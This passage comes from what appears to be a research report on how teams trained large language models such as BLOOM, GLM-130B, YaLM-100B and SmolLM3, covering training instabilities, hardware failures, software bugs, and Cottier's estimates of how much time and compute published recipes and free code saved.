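At GPT-2's width of 1,600, the default gives a factor of 0.8. At 16,384 it gives 2.56, so the numbers more than double at each multiplication unless something shrinks them. The team replaced the default with a rule from the paper *Transformers without Tears*, $\sigma = \sqrt{2/(5H)}$, which gives a factor of 0.63 at any width. *Lessons learned*, the team's summary of the trial, records a $\sigma$ of about 0.006 for a version with a width of 11,600.

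Meta found the same value at about the same time in a Megatron example script for a 175-billion-parameter model. Nvidia's package included this suitable value, but the default in another file was unsuitable, and users had to know that the setting mattered before they would look for a better one.

The team then added a normalisation step directly after the embeddings. It got the idea from bitsandbytes, a library for reducing memory use. The step greatly reduced the spikes that training could not recover from.

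Other changes helped less. An attempt with half the learning rate began on 18 October, according to the timestamps in BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs*. It looked promising until the loss spiked after about 11,500 updates. The loss took some 2,000 updates to recover, and the team put that attempt on hold. More often, training never recovered from a spike, and sometimes it diverged slowly without one. Changing the random seed, which alters the order of the text, usually only moved the problem elsewhere. The team also tried a longer rise in the learning rate, a less extreme model shape, Li's method and a version of attention that was less prone to overflow.

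One remedy was to return to a checkpoint saved before the instability and skip the batches that had followed, such as those for updates 8,401 to 8,800. Google used a similar method with PaLM but did not publish its account until April 2022.

BigScience started with Adam's usual β₂ of 0.999 and changed it to 0.95 during the trial because the model learned faster with the lower setting. Like Meta, the team used computing time to find a value that the GPT-3 paper had already given.

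The trial lasted at least nine weeks. BigScience was saving logs by 24 September 2021, according to its *tr8-104B-logs* (2021), and saved the last on 30 November. Hugging Face describes the trial as several months of work and a "complete failure", and concludes that nobody should train huge models in FP16. Engineers at Nvidia and Microsoft had given the same advice after training their 530-billion-parameter model.

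That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. OpenAI and Meta both completed models of this size in FP16, although Meta had great difficulty. BigScience also changed the model's shape, training text, position encoding and chips between the trial and BLOOM, so comparing the two runs does not isolate the effect of the number format. But BF16 needs no loss scaling, so a team that could not risk another failure had good reason to switch.

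### Choosing a design with small models

BigScience tested several design choices for the final model on models with 1.3 billion parameters. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports average scores on 27 language tasks with no examples in the prompt, where random guessing gives 33.3%. The training text and the length of training differ between the rows below, so scores are comparable only within a row.

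| Choice | Average scores (%) | Used in BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | none 41.2, learned 41.7, rotary 41.5, ALiBi 43.7 | ALiBi |
| Normalisation after the embeddings | without 43.5, with 42.2 | with |
| Function in the feed-forward part | GeLU 42.8, SwiGLU 43.0 | GeLU |
| Languages in the training text | English only 41.7, thirteen languages 38.6 | 46 languages and code |

ALiBi replaces GPT-3's learned position embeddings with a penalty that lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance, at a rate that differs between heads. In BLOOM, head $i$ of 112 subtracts $2^{-8i/112}$ from the score for every position of distance. That is about 0.95 for the first head, which therefore attends mostly to the nearest tokens, and 1/256 for the last, which can attend to tokens hundreds of positions back with little penalty. ALiBi scored two points higher than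 GPT-3's method, the largest gain in the design tests.

The normalisation step that had steadied the trial lowered the model's score by 1.2 points, about an eighth of the model's margin over guessing. BigScience kept the step to guard against instability. *BLOOM* acknowledges that it may have been unnecessary, because it had stabilised training in FP16, whereas BLOOM used BF16. The paper also questions whether results from 1.3 billion parameters carry over to the full size, since other researchers had found that models above 6.7 billion develop unusually large internal values. The step's effect on BLOOM's own score is therefore unknown.

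The team rejected SwiGLU, a newer activation function, because it made training slower. It later found that the slowdown came mainly from setting the size of the feed-forward layers to 5,456, which is not a multiple of 32. GPUs process numbers in groups of 32. Le Scao and colleagues recommend SwiGLU for future models. A published recipe that mentioned the multiple of 32 would have prevented BigScience's wrong decision, though it was a minor one.

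In the tests, BigScience's best 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, scored 43.5%, while the OpenAI model believed to be the same size scored 45.3%. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on a filtered web crawl scored 47.1%, below the 49.3% of an OpenAI model about half its size. Le Scao and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, but they cannot check without OpenAI's data. Their results strengthen the suspicion that Meta's training text held OPT-175B back.

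### Fitting the model to the grant

BigScience worked out the model's size from its allocation, 18 weeks on 416 A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. It set 32 of them aside as spares, which left

$$384 \times 18 \times 7 \times 24 \approx 1.16 \text{ million GPU-hours}.$$

The team assumed 100 trillion useful FLOPs a second per GPU, subtracted a safety margin and estimated a total budget of about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs, 23% more than GPT-3's training had used. Its own scaling tests suggested training a model with 392 billion parameters on 165 billion tokens. But the rarer languages needed more text than that, so the team decided on 300 to 400 billion tokens, which left enough compute for about 160 to 200 billion parameters. DeepMind's March 2022 formula would have given only 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, but the team did not have that much multilingual text.

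Nvidia's published rules narrowed the search for a model shape, but BigScience still had to time 20 candidates on the cluster. The theory that AI21 had used for Jurassic-1 favoured about 80 layers, but BigScience chose a model with 70 layers and a width of 14,336 because it ran 3% faster than a comparable one with 82 layers. In *Challenges in Bringing Large Language Models to the Market* (Launay, 2022), a participant from the French company LightOn says that more than 100 configurations were tested for BLOOM and calls performance tuning "magic".

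The final layout split each layer across four GPUs and the stack of layers into 12 stages, so each copy of the model took 48 GPUs, and the cluster ran eight copies. BLOOM's large vocabulary of 250,680 entries gave its embeddings 3.6 billion parameters, compared with 2.5 billion in a layer. If the software had ignored the embeddings when dividing up the layers, the GPUs at both ends of the pipeline would have used much more memory than the others. BigScience had the software count the embeddings as a layer at each end, which made 72 units, or six per stage.

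GPT-3's small starting batches did not suit this layout. OpenAI had started with batches of 32,000 tokens, or 16 sequences, and BigScience planned to do the same. That gave each of the eight copies of the model two sequences, which BLOOM's software processed as a single microbatch. Only one of the 12 stages could then work at a time, and each GPU ran at 8 trillion FLOPs a second. According to *tr11 176B ML*, BigScience's specification of the final run, the planned schedule would have kept training at very low speed for more than three days. The team started with 192 sequences instead, and each GPU ran at 73 trillion FLOPs a second.

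### Two months of preparation

Hugging Face describes the two months before training began in March 2022 as the hardest part of the project. The A100s became available only at the last moment, and the grant was limited in time, so every week of preparation could have left less time for training.

Ruwase had written the BF16 optimizer in January, and the team still had to debug it. Its main purpose was to add up gradients in 32 bits. At full batch size, each copy of BLOOM summed the gradients from 128 microbatches before each update. In BF16, rounding would have lost small gradients added to a large running total. The optimizer also updated a 32-bit copy of the parameters, a precaution DeepMind had recommended after training Gopher.

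This software was still unfinished, so BigScience ran a development branch of DeepSpeed and a pre-release version of PyTorch, the free framework DeepSpeed is built on. The then-current release of PyTorch could not exchange BF16 numbers between GPUs. PyTorch's developers fixed several bugs for the project during the preparations. BigScience also set the model's initial weights using a rule from the paper on the 530-billion-parameter model. At BLOOM's width, the rule gives a standard deviation of 0.0048, slightly lower than in the trial.

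The program then hung, but only when it ran on 40 or more servers, so smaller tests had not revealed the fault. The team fixed it with a setting that makes the program wait for each GPU operation to finish before launching the next. This should have slowed training badly but barely affected its speed. The team also had to split the optimizer's parameters into smaller groups to prevent another hang. It does not seem to have learned why the setting worked, and a lab with different servers could not have known whether it needed the same setting.

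### The final run

Training started on 11 March 2022. By 28 June, BLOOM had gone through all its training text once, about 325 billion tokens, and BigScience continued into July because it had computing time left. At full batch size, an update took about 105 seconds and processed 4.19 million tokens. Without the repeated prediction step, each GPU's speed was

$$\frac{6 \times (176 \times 10^9) \times (4.19 \times 10^6)}{384 \times 105} \approx 110 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOPs a second},$$

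or 35% of peak. BigScience reports 150 trillion, or 48%, because it counts the repeated work. Both figures are close to Meta's and to Nvidia's own for GPT-3, so a public project with the free code and its authors' advice could match the speeds of the large companies.

BLOOM's training run also lost much less time than Meta's. At full speed, training on 325 billion tokens would have taken 94 days. BigScience needed 109, so it progressed at 86% of the ideal rate. A similar calculation gives 52 to 59% for Meta. Part of the difference comes from BigScience's smaller cluster, since 384 GPUs break down less often than 992, but Hugging Face also reports no major problems with the training loss. It calls the run "surprisingly smooth", and one person was usually enough to monitor it.

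Hardware failures were the main problem. One or two GPUs failed each week, which, according to Hugging Face, is normal for a new cluster of this size. BigScience had planned to save a checkpoint every 250 updates, about eight hours apart at full batch size. After losing several hours of work in a crash, it shortened the interval, eventually to 100 updates, or three hours. After that, each failure erased an hour and a half of training on average, or one or two days over the whole run. Spare servers took over while the supercomputer's staff replaced the broken parts.

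Training stopped for five to ten hours at a time when disks filled up or a PyTorch bug left processes waiting for one another. EleutherAI had also run out of disk space. Each BLOOM checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes, so any team saving one every few hours would have had to manage storage carefully. Any lab training a model of this size would also have had to deal with failing GPUs, decide how often to save checkpoints, and balance the pipeline stages.

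The way Jean Zay was run also created work for the team. Its scheduling program stopped every job after 100 hours, so the team queued a series of jobs, each continuing from the last checkpoint. Only the person who had started a job could stop it, which was a problem for a group spread between Europe and western Canada. The engineers therefore made the training program check for a particular file before every update and shut down if the file existed, so any of them could stop the run by creating it.

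On 4 July the project went from 48 servers to 24. DeepSpeed's checkpoints were tied to the number of GPUs and the way the model was split, so the team had to write a converter that reassembled each parameter and its optimizer data into a separate file. The conversion took about 50 minutes, after which training could resume.

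## GLM-130B and later teams: learning from written accounts of training failures

By the summer of 2022, BigScience and Meta had both published dated notes on what went wrong in their training runs. If such notes pass on tacit knowledge, later teams should have been able to avoid some of the same failures. GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua University in Beijing, came too early to benefit fully. When its developers planned it in December 2021, they looked for accounts of how other labs had trained GPT-3 and Gopher and what problems they had met, and found little. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, therefore included a month-by-month timeline of their own failures. (The first author, Aohan Zeng, is not the Zeng who led the PanGu-α paper.)

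GLM-130B is a dense model with 130 billion parameters. The start-up Zhipu AI paid for 768 A100s, and training on 400 billion tokens of English and Chinese ran from 6 May to 3 July 2022. By the usual formula, that took 3.12 × 10²³ FLOPs, almost exactly GPT-3's total. The team copied GPT-3's width, Adam settings, weight decay and clipping limit, but used a different basic design. GPT-3 predicts each token from only the tokens before it, while GLM-130B learns to fill in blanks and can use the text on both sides of a gap.

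### More than thirty failed trials

The developers had expected a model of this size to behave much like one with 10 billion parameters. More than 30 preliminary trials at around 100 billion parameters then failed. The table lists some of the problems the developers reported.

| 2022 | Problem | Cause or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| January | Machines failed often and at random | The team ran a hardware test before every run |
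| February | Training ran much slower than calculated | GPU speed depended heavily on the shape of the input |
| March | Runs did not resume correctly from checkpoints | The team's data-loading program did not save the state of its random seed |
| March | Batches of up to 12,000 sequences harmed learning | Chips with little memory forced the team to use many pipeline stages, which need large batches |
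| April | A trial still failed to converge after a week | Different pipeline stages loaded different data |

A recipe is little help with some problems, such as the April fault. In a pipeline, the first stage reads the text and the last stage compares the model's predictions with the correct answers. The stages used different random seeds, so the last stage was comparing predictions about one text with the answers for another, which no change to the learning rate could have fixed.

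The team also had to move its code between different kinds of chips. Nobody offered it enough GPUs until late April, so it ran trials on Chinese chips from Huawei, Hygon and Sunway as well as on Nvidia's. On one system it could not start a job on more than 2,000 machines until it changed Linux's network settings. Specialists in parallel computing from another Tsinghua group helped fix most of the bugs. The team still needed such people even with free code, and it spent part of February debugging the pipeline in Megatron and DeepSpeed.

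### Scaling down the embedding gradient

Other failures came from the model itself. Zeng and colleagues noticed that training usually collapsed a few updates after the length of the gradient jumped. The jump usually came from the embedding layer. Early in training, this layer's gradient was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers, and it fluctuated wildly.

Their remedy was to make that one gradient smaller without changing the model's predictions. If $E$ is the output of the embedding layer, the program replaces it with

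$$E' = \alpha E + (1-\alpha)\,\text{detach}(E).$$

The detach operation returns the same numbers but makes the software treat them as constants when it computes the gradient. The two terms add up to $E$, so the prediction stays the same. Only the first term passes a gradient back, so the embedding layer receives $\alpha$ times its normal gradient. The change takes one line of code, and the team set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

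The reason this works is not obvious, because Adam scales each gradient by its recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor of 0.1 within a few dozen updates. The benefit probably comes partly from gradient clipping, which shrinks all layers' gradients by the same factor. Suppose the embedding gradient jumps from a length of 20 to 170 while the other layers' gradients stay at a combined length of 5. Clipping then shrinks the other layers' gradients about eight times as much as before, even though they haven't changed. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the embedding gradient jumps from 2 to 17, and clipping shrinks the others only about three times as much. Smaller embedding gradients are also less likely to overflow in FP16, the number format the team used.

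The fix came from CogView, an earlier image generator from the same Tsinghua group, and had been in print since 2021. But it reached GLM-130B through people who already knew it, including Ming Ding, who had led CogView and also worked on GLM-130B's stability.

The team made two other changes for stability. The first was to adopt DeepNorm, which Microsoft researchers had published in March 2022, two months before the final run. GPT-3's design normalises the numbers entering each part of a layer but lets the running total that passes from layer to layer keep growing. DeepNorm multiplies this total by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of layers, adds the layer's output, and normalises the result. For GLM-130B's 70 layers the factor is about 12, so no single layer can change the total much.

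The second change was to use 32-bit numbers for the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights, because the scores had grown too large for FP16. According to the timeline, training still diverged with DeepNorm and succeeded once the team made this change. In the paper's list of lessons, the team credits DeepNorm and the smaller embedding gradient but leaves out the 32-bit softmax. Another team that read only the lessons could have missed a step that may have been essential, so the timeline was also worth publishing.

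### What the team took from BigScience and Meta

BigScience had stabilised its trial model by adding a normalisation step after the embeddings. The Tsinghua team tried this in April 2022 alongside its own method and found that the two stabilised training almost equally well. But BigScience had also reported that the step lowered a small model's test scores, and Zeng and colleagues cite this as a reason to avoid it. This is the clearest case of a published failure helping the team, because measuring the drop in scores at full size would have been expensive.

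The team used FP16 despite Hugging Face's advice to avoid it. In its tests BF16 used about 15% more memory, and older chips such as the V100 did not support it, so fewer people could have run the finished model. The run succeeded, which is further evidence that the advice was too strong. However, the team spent months studying loss spikes that it blamed partly on FP16.

Meta published its logbook in the month GLM-130B's final run began, too late to help with the earlier trials. The run diverged three times in its later stages. Reducing the embedding gradient helped. Lowering the learning rate and skipping batches, as Meta, Google and BigScience had done, helped only sometimes. Zeng and colleagues describe Meta's and BigScience's problems as concurrent and similar to their own. That is fair, since the three teams mostly found their remedies separately.

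The months of trials helped the final run. The team reports a utilisation of 32.5%, not counting repeated work. At that rate, training on 400 billion tokens would take about 46 days. The run took 58 days, so it progressed at about 80% of the ideal rate despite numerous hardware failures. The rate was 86% for BLOOM and between 52% and 59% for OPT-175B.

With five examples per question, the finished GLM-130B scored 44.8% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. On BIG-bench-lite, a set of 24 varied tasks, GLM-130B gained less from examples than GPT-3 did. Three examples raised GLM-130B's score from 13.3 to 15.1, while GPT-3's rose from 4.4 to 13.2.

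Published advice also helps only if people find it in time. The original GLM design marked each token's position with two numbers. The GLM-130B team wanted to use RoPE, a newer position encoding, and thought it would not work with two numbers, so they used one. Weeks into training, they found instructions for the two-number version on the blog of RoPE's inventor.

### YaLM-100B

Yandex, the Russian search company, released a 100-billion-parameter model, YaLM-100B, in June 2022. According to the model's description, *YaLM 100B*, the company trained it with DeepSpeed and drew on an example from Megatron-LM. Training took 65 days on 800 A100s and covered 300 billion tokens, three-quarters of them Russian and most of the rest from the Pile.

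YaLM-100B was also prone to divergence. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Everyone is Open Sourcing their Language Models*, the developers used BF16 for the parameters and a more precise format for sensitive calculations. They also added a normalisation step after the embeddings and trained on easier data first. BigScience had tried similar methods, except the more precise format, in its trial or in BLOOM. Yandex may have copied these methods or found them independently, but a team with BigScience's notes would have had a good list of things to try.

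The Yandex developers used a profiler, which measures how long each operation takes, and found that one operation took almost half the training time. Merging small GPU operations made training nearly 1.5 times as fast. They used ZeRO to save memory, and gained another 80% in speed by having the GPUs fetch each layer's parameters in advance.

Even so, the run was slow. Over the whole 65 days, each GPU averaged

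$$\frac{6 \times (100 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9)}{800 \times 65 \times 86{,}400} \approx 40 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOPs a second},$$

or 13% of peak. The same calculation gives 26% for GLM-130B. Lost time counts against both teams, and Yandex may have lost more of it to divergence. But Nvidia had shown in April 2021 that ZeRO's third stage, which Yandex seems to have used, slows down badly on many hundreds of GPUs, while GLM-130B combined tensor and pipeline parallelism as Nvidia recommended. Yandex seems to have put a lot of work into improving a method that public measurements had already shown to be the slower one at this scale.

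Yandex explained its openness by arguing that research could slow down unless developers shared their best practices, as Silicon Republic's *Russia’s Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* reports. Yandex (2024) later turned some of its experience into free software by releasing YaFSDP, which divides a model's data among GPUs. It reported that YaFSDP was up to 26% faster than FSDP, the software Meta had used for OPT-175B.

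### From logbooks to playbooks

Few teams copied the practice of publishing a logbook. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), a page in a free online handbook, calls such logs one of the best sources on training instability but lists only six from 2021 to 2023. Three come from projects that Hugging Face led, and none from OpenAI, Google or DeepMind.

Hugging Face later published a fuller account in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a book-length guide based on its training of SmolLM3, which it had released that July. SmolLM3 has only 3 billion parameters, but it trained on 11 trillion tokens. That took about 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, nearly two-thirds of GPT-3's compute. The run lasted almost a month on 384 H100s.

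The team was unusually well prepared. It had already trained several models, and it used public datasets and Hugging Face's own training code, Nanotron. The playbook describes Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed as hard for beginners and lists Megatron-LM at 269,000 lines of code, about four times as many as Nanotron. The team also tested every change to the design and the data in trial runs of 100 billion tokens.

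The full run slowed down within hours. The dataset took up 24 terabytes, and the cluster's shared storage had begun moving parts of it elsewhere to make room. The team copied the data to every server and kept a spare server loaded with it, because replacing a failed machine would otherwise have taken at least an hour and a half. But the speed still dropped at intervals, even on a single server. The team eventually traced this to Nanotron's data loader. It built an index that grew with the planned number of updates, and the trial runs had been too short to reveal the problem.

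Hugging Face then switched to an older loader derived from Megatron-LM, and the loss became noisier. The engineers recognised the pattern from a bug they had seen a few years earlier. The loader read each document's passages in order, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill a whole batch. New teams lack this sort of tacit knowledge about what a noisy curve might mean, but the playbook now includes at least this example.

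A supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory (2026) also teaches some of these lessons. According to its slides, the same seed, data files and mixing weights should produce the same batch on every chip in every run. The Tsinghua team broke that rule in April 2022 by using mismatched seeds. The course also advises against placing data sources one after another, because their order then affects the result, and against changing the tokenizer late, because converting two trillion tokens again can use up a project's whole computing grant.

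### One seed for two GPUs

The most expensive fault in the SmolLM3 run took longer to appear. Training seemed to go well for two days, but at about a trillion tokens the model scored worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same stage.

SmolLM3 was too large for one GPU, so the team used tensor parallelism to split each layer across two GPUs. Each GPU drew random starting values for its half of the parameters, but Nanotron gave both the same random seed, so they drew the same numbers.

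Hugging Face describes the result only as correlated starting values that made training less efficient, but the damage may have gone further. When two GPUs each hold half of the feed-forward matrices $A$ and $B$, as in Megatron, the layer's output is

$$\text{GeLU}(XA_1)B_1 + \text{GeLU}(XA_2)B_2.$$

(SmolLM3 uses a slightly different function, but the argument is the same.) If $A_1 = A_2$ and $B_1 = B_2$, the two terms are equal, and so are the gradients of the two halves. Training then does little to make the halves differ, and the second GPU mostly repeats the work of the first. This would explain why a model with 3 billion parameters performed like one with about half as many.

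The team found the bug within a day of noticing the low scores and fixed it by adding each GPU's number to the seed. But it had to start again and lost about a trillion tokens of training.

Advice about this kind of bug was available. Meta's team had lost runs to a fault in its tensor-parallel code in 2021, and Hugging Face's staff had worked with Megatron on BLOOM. Megatron-LM's code gives each GPU in a tensor-parallel group a different seed, so a team using it directly would have avoided this bug. But Hugging Face had written its own program, and its staff could not have identified the faulty line from a general warning about tensor parallelism.

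The usual check, which compares a small model run whole with the same model split across GPUs, would probably have missed the bug as well. Both versions normally start from the same parameters, and this bug affected only how the program set those starting parameters. Hugging Face's trial runs missed it because every 3-billion-parameter version used tensor parallelism and had the same fault, so comparisons between them looked sensible. The team found the bug only by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch with and without tensor parallelism.

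SmolLM2's saved results exposed the problem, because the loss looked normal. A new team has no such history, so the playbook advises asking the developers of a comparable open model for their intermediate checkpoints. It also calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" in which teams that train more often improve faster.

On the other hand, according to the playbook's estimate, two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. There is also some evidence that its recipe works for others. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher reproduced the later stages of training in a matter of weeks on a single server, using a recipe based mainly on SmolLM3's. These stages turn a finished base model into an assistant that can reason. They need far less compute than the main run, so a mistake wastes less of it and the researcher can try again.

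SmolLM3's main run seems to have had no serious divergence, unlike those of OPT-175B and GLM-130B. Published remedies may be part of the reason, but small models trained with cautious settings rarely have loss spikes anyway. The team lost time to faults in its own storage and software, where other teams' notes helped least.

### Hardware that gives wrong answers

Larger clusters have also brought silent data corruption, which the accounts from 2022 did not prepare anyone for. In a July 2025 post about hardware reliability, Meta reports that hardware caused more than 66% of the interruptions in training its Llama 3 models. Most hardware failures are visible, but in a silent data corruption, a chip calculates a wrong result and training continues.

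Meta puts the rate at about one device in a thousand, which would mean about 16 faulty chips in a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, roughly what Llama 3 used. Random bit errors, the older concern, had affected about one device in a million.

Sometimes the wrong result is not a valid number, and it spreads through the calculations until the whole cluster stops. In other cases it is a plausible but incorrect gradient, which all the GPUs then use in their updates. The model may then stop improving, or the gradients may suddenly grow. Meta warns that such an error can take weeks or months to notice.

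An engineer who sees the gradients grow might follow OPT-175B's logbook by going back to a checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, but the faulty chip would still be in the cluster. Meta instead repeats short training runs on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster until it has isolated the fault. This can fail because the error may appear only with certain data or at a certain temperature. Meta also tests all its machines every 45 to 60 days, an interval longer than SmolLM3's entire training run. A team that rents a cluster for a month can read about the problem in Meta's post, but it has to rely on the cluster's owner for most of the testing.

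### AI agents that debug training

By February 2026, AI agents were doing some of this debugging. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes how researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug that model's training run. Codex tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes, and built tools that helped the researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones. Engineers also used it to find faults in the software that runs the finished model.

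OpenAI does not describe any particular training fault that Codex found or estimate how much debugging time it saved. Its account shows that agents were being used for this work, but not which problems still needed an experienced engineer.

AI agents could make written accounts more useful. An agent that can search the web might have found the RoPE instructions before GLM-130B's training began. It could also compare a new program with Megatron-LM line by line, which might have revealed SmolLM3's repeated seed. Silent hardware errors would be harder for an agent to find because the chip doesn't record them.

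## How much time the published materials saved

Meta finished OPT-175B twenty months after the GPT-3 paper came out, but its engineers worked on the model for only about eleven weeks. A better recipe or better code could have shortened those eleven weeks, but it could have shortened the seventeen months before them only if it had led Meta to start earlier. In the table, "lag" is the time from the GPT-3 paper to the end of training, and "work" is the time from the project's first recorded step to the end of training.

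| Model | Taken from the GPT-3 paper | Taken from free code | The team's own work | Lag (months) | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | perhaps some settings | none, only published methods | training code, lower clipping limit | 7 | about a year |
| PanGu-α | basic design, some optimizer settings | none | software for Huawei's chips, learning rate | 11 at most | unknown |
| HyperCLOVA | learning rates, model sizes between OpenAI's | Megatron-LM | Korean tokenizer and text | about 12 | about 7 months |
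| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | learning rate, batch size, training length | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | shape, vocabulary, fixes to the parallel code | about 13 | unknown |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | most settings, trend in learning rates | the two companies' own code | starting values, training text | about 14 | unknown |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | most settings | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | training text, network and storage | 20 | 13 months |
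| OPT-175B | design and most settings | Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism | rescuing diverged runs, restarts | 20 | 11 weeks |
| BLOOM | learning rate, optimizer settings | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, with their authors' help | position encoding, checkpoint converter | 26 | 10 months |
| GLM-130B | width, optimizer settings | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | smaller embedding gradient, data loading | 26 | 7 months |

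The work times start from different points. GPT-NeoX-20B's starts with the creation of the code repository, BLOOM's with the first logs of the 104-billion-parameter trial, and GLM-130B's with the planning stage. Most of the teams had also trained smaller models beforehand, so the figures understate their preparation.

The teams that used the most published material tended to finish last, but the material probably did not slow them down. Teams with fewer chips and less experience relied on it more, and they also started later or waited longer for hardware. Measuring the time it saved requires estimating how long each team would have taken without it.

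### Cottier's estimates

Cottier made several estimates of this kind in 2022, with 90% intervals.

| Material | Estimated effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters (published) | saved 8% of the total compute cost of a replication | 1 to 20% |
| The same, for GPT-NeoX-20B | saved two weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code (withheld) | would have saved GPT-NeoX-20B two months | 1 to 6 months |
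| The same, for OPT-175B | would have saved two weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them (mostly withheld) | their absence delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

The figure of 8% rests on two guesses. A researcher at an industry lab told Cottier that tuning hyperparameters takes perhaps 10% of a project's compute, and Cottier's own guess was 35%. He gave the researcher three times as much weight:

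$$0.75 \times 10\% + 0.25 \times 35\% \approx 16\%.$$

He then halved the result, because a lab without GPT-3's settings could still have started from other models' settings. For a project of OPT-175B's size, he estimates the saving at $440,000, with an interval of $68,000 to $1.6 million.

Meta's experience suggests that a saving of 8% is at least plausible. Cottier gives 78 days for the whole project, so 8% would be about six days. Zhang puts the final run at 56 days, which leaves about 22 days for the false starts with other settings. A software bug took up part of that time, but following the published table from the start could easily have saved six days.

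Cottier gives two figures for how much time the hyperparameters saved EleutherAI. He puts it at two weeks in his detailed account, but at one month, with an interval of zero to three months, in his summary, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He does not explain the difference.

The figures for training code concern a program that OpenAI never released. Cottier gives no figure for the time saved by Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed. He writes only that Megatron-LM's help is hard to quantify and that it probably made assembling a capable team much easier. The summary obscures this distinction by attributing the two-month delay to a lack of "existing open-source implementations", although EleutherAI was already using both packages.

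The two months are therefore the time GPT-3's code would have saved a team that already had Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. A first working program usually saves more time than a second, so having neither package would probably have delayed EleutherAI by more than two months. The volunteers also worked part-time, so their delays were longer than a full-time team's would be.

Cottier concludes that published descriptions of methods did more to spread GPT-3-like models than published code. His estimates for GPT-NeoX-20B give this little support: he estimates that knowing the hyperparameters saved two weeks, while the missing code would have saved two months. The descriptions also covered the architecture and training methods, which he does not estimate separately. He spent about 500 hours on the study and consulted some 30 people, but he warns that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and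 intuition than on hard evidence.

### What efficient code was worth

Cottier also has a formula for the cost of a project's computing, which makes it possible to put a price on faster software:

$$B = \frac{K \times Q \times p \times D}{U}.$$

- $B$ is the total compute budget.
- $K$ is the total compute, including tests and failed runs, divided by the compute of the final run. Cottier's central guess is 3.
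- $Q$ is the compute of the final run.
- $p$ is the rental price per FLOP if the chip ran at its peak speed.
- $D$ is the discount factor. It is 1 at the full rental price, 0.63 with a one-year contract at Google Cloud, and, by Cottier's assumption, 0.3 for a lab that owns its chips.
- $U$ is utilisation.

Google Cloud charged $2.93 an hour for an A100. At that price, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs would cost about $820,000 if the chips always ran at their peak. With $K$ at 3, no discount and OPT-175B's utilisation of 47%, the budget is

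$$B = \frac{3 \times \$820{,}000}{0.47} \approx \$5.2 \text{ million}.$$

At half that utilisation, the cost is $10.5 million. The faster software therefore saves about $5.2 million at the full price, $3.3 million with a one-year contract, and $1.6 million for a lab that owns its chips. Cottier assumes an engineer earns $150,000 a year, so $5.2 million would pay for about 35 years of an engineer's work.

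The calculation slightly overstates Meta's efficiency, because 47% was the highest utilisation Meta reported and seems to include repeated work that is not counted in GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs. At the comparable utilisation of 35%, the budget is $7.0 million, and halving that utilisation would raise it to $14 million.

Meta could realistically have reached only half the utilisation it did, since Naver averaged 20% with Megatron-LM and Yandex 13% with DeepSpeed. But free code doesn't explain the whole difference, because Meta wrote part of its software itself. A closer comparison is Nvidia's test of ZeRO's third stage without tensor parallelism, which reached 28% on 768 A100s. At 28%, the first calculation gives a cost of $8.7 million, so adding Megatron's tensor parallelism might have saved Meta about $3.5 million. Meta could also have written that part itself, in which case the free code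 saved it some weeks of engineering instead.

Experience affects the other terms in the formula too. Cottier describes two teams that could both have trained a GPT-3 equivalent on A100s.

| | Leading lab | Four people with two years' combined experience |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute divided by final run ($K$) | 2 | 5 |
| Utilisation ($U$) | 50% | 30% |
| Discount factor ($D$) | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Budget ($B$) | $1.0 million | $8.6 million |

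The small team pays almost nine times as much, because failed attempts multiply its cost by 2.5, rental terms by 2.1 and lower utilisation by 1.7. Free code helps mainly with utilisation, the smallest of the three factors. It can also prevent some failed attempts, but avoiding them depends more on the judgement that engineers gain from earlier runs.

These values are assumptions, and EleutherAI's experience did not match them. Its total compute was 1.5 times that of its final run, a lower ratio than Cottier assumes for a leading lab, although Stella Biderman attributed this partly to luck.

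### Newer chips or better software

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total compute cost | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are Cottier's estimates. His total for OPT-175B agrees with the $5.6 million it costs to rent 1,024 A100s for 78 days at the full price. His figure for the final run looks too low. The run took 56 days, and the chips would have cost about $2.5 million for that time even with a one-year contract. He seems to have priced only the 33 days that an uninterrupted run would have taken.

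Cottier attributes most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run to newer GPUs. When he compared them, Google Cloud charged about the same for a V100 as for an A100, which has 2.5 times the peak speed. He puts the A100's full advantage at up to sixfold because it also has more memory, and a model needs more than twice as many V100s to fit. This partly counts the same gain twice, because the extra V100s also add computing power and training finishes sooner. More memory lowers the cost only if it raises utilisation.

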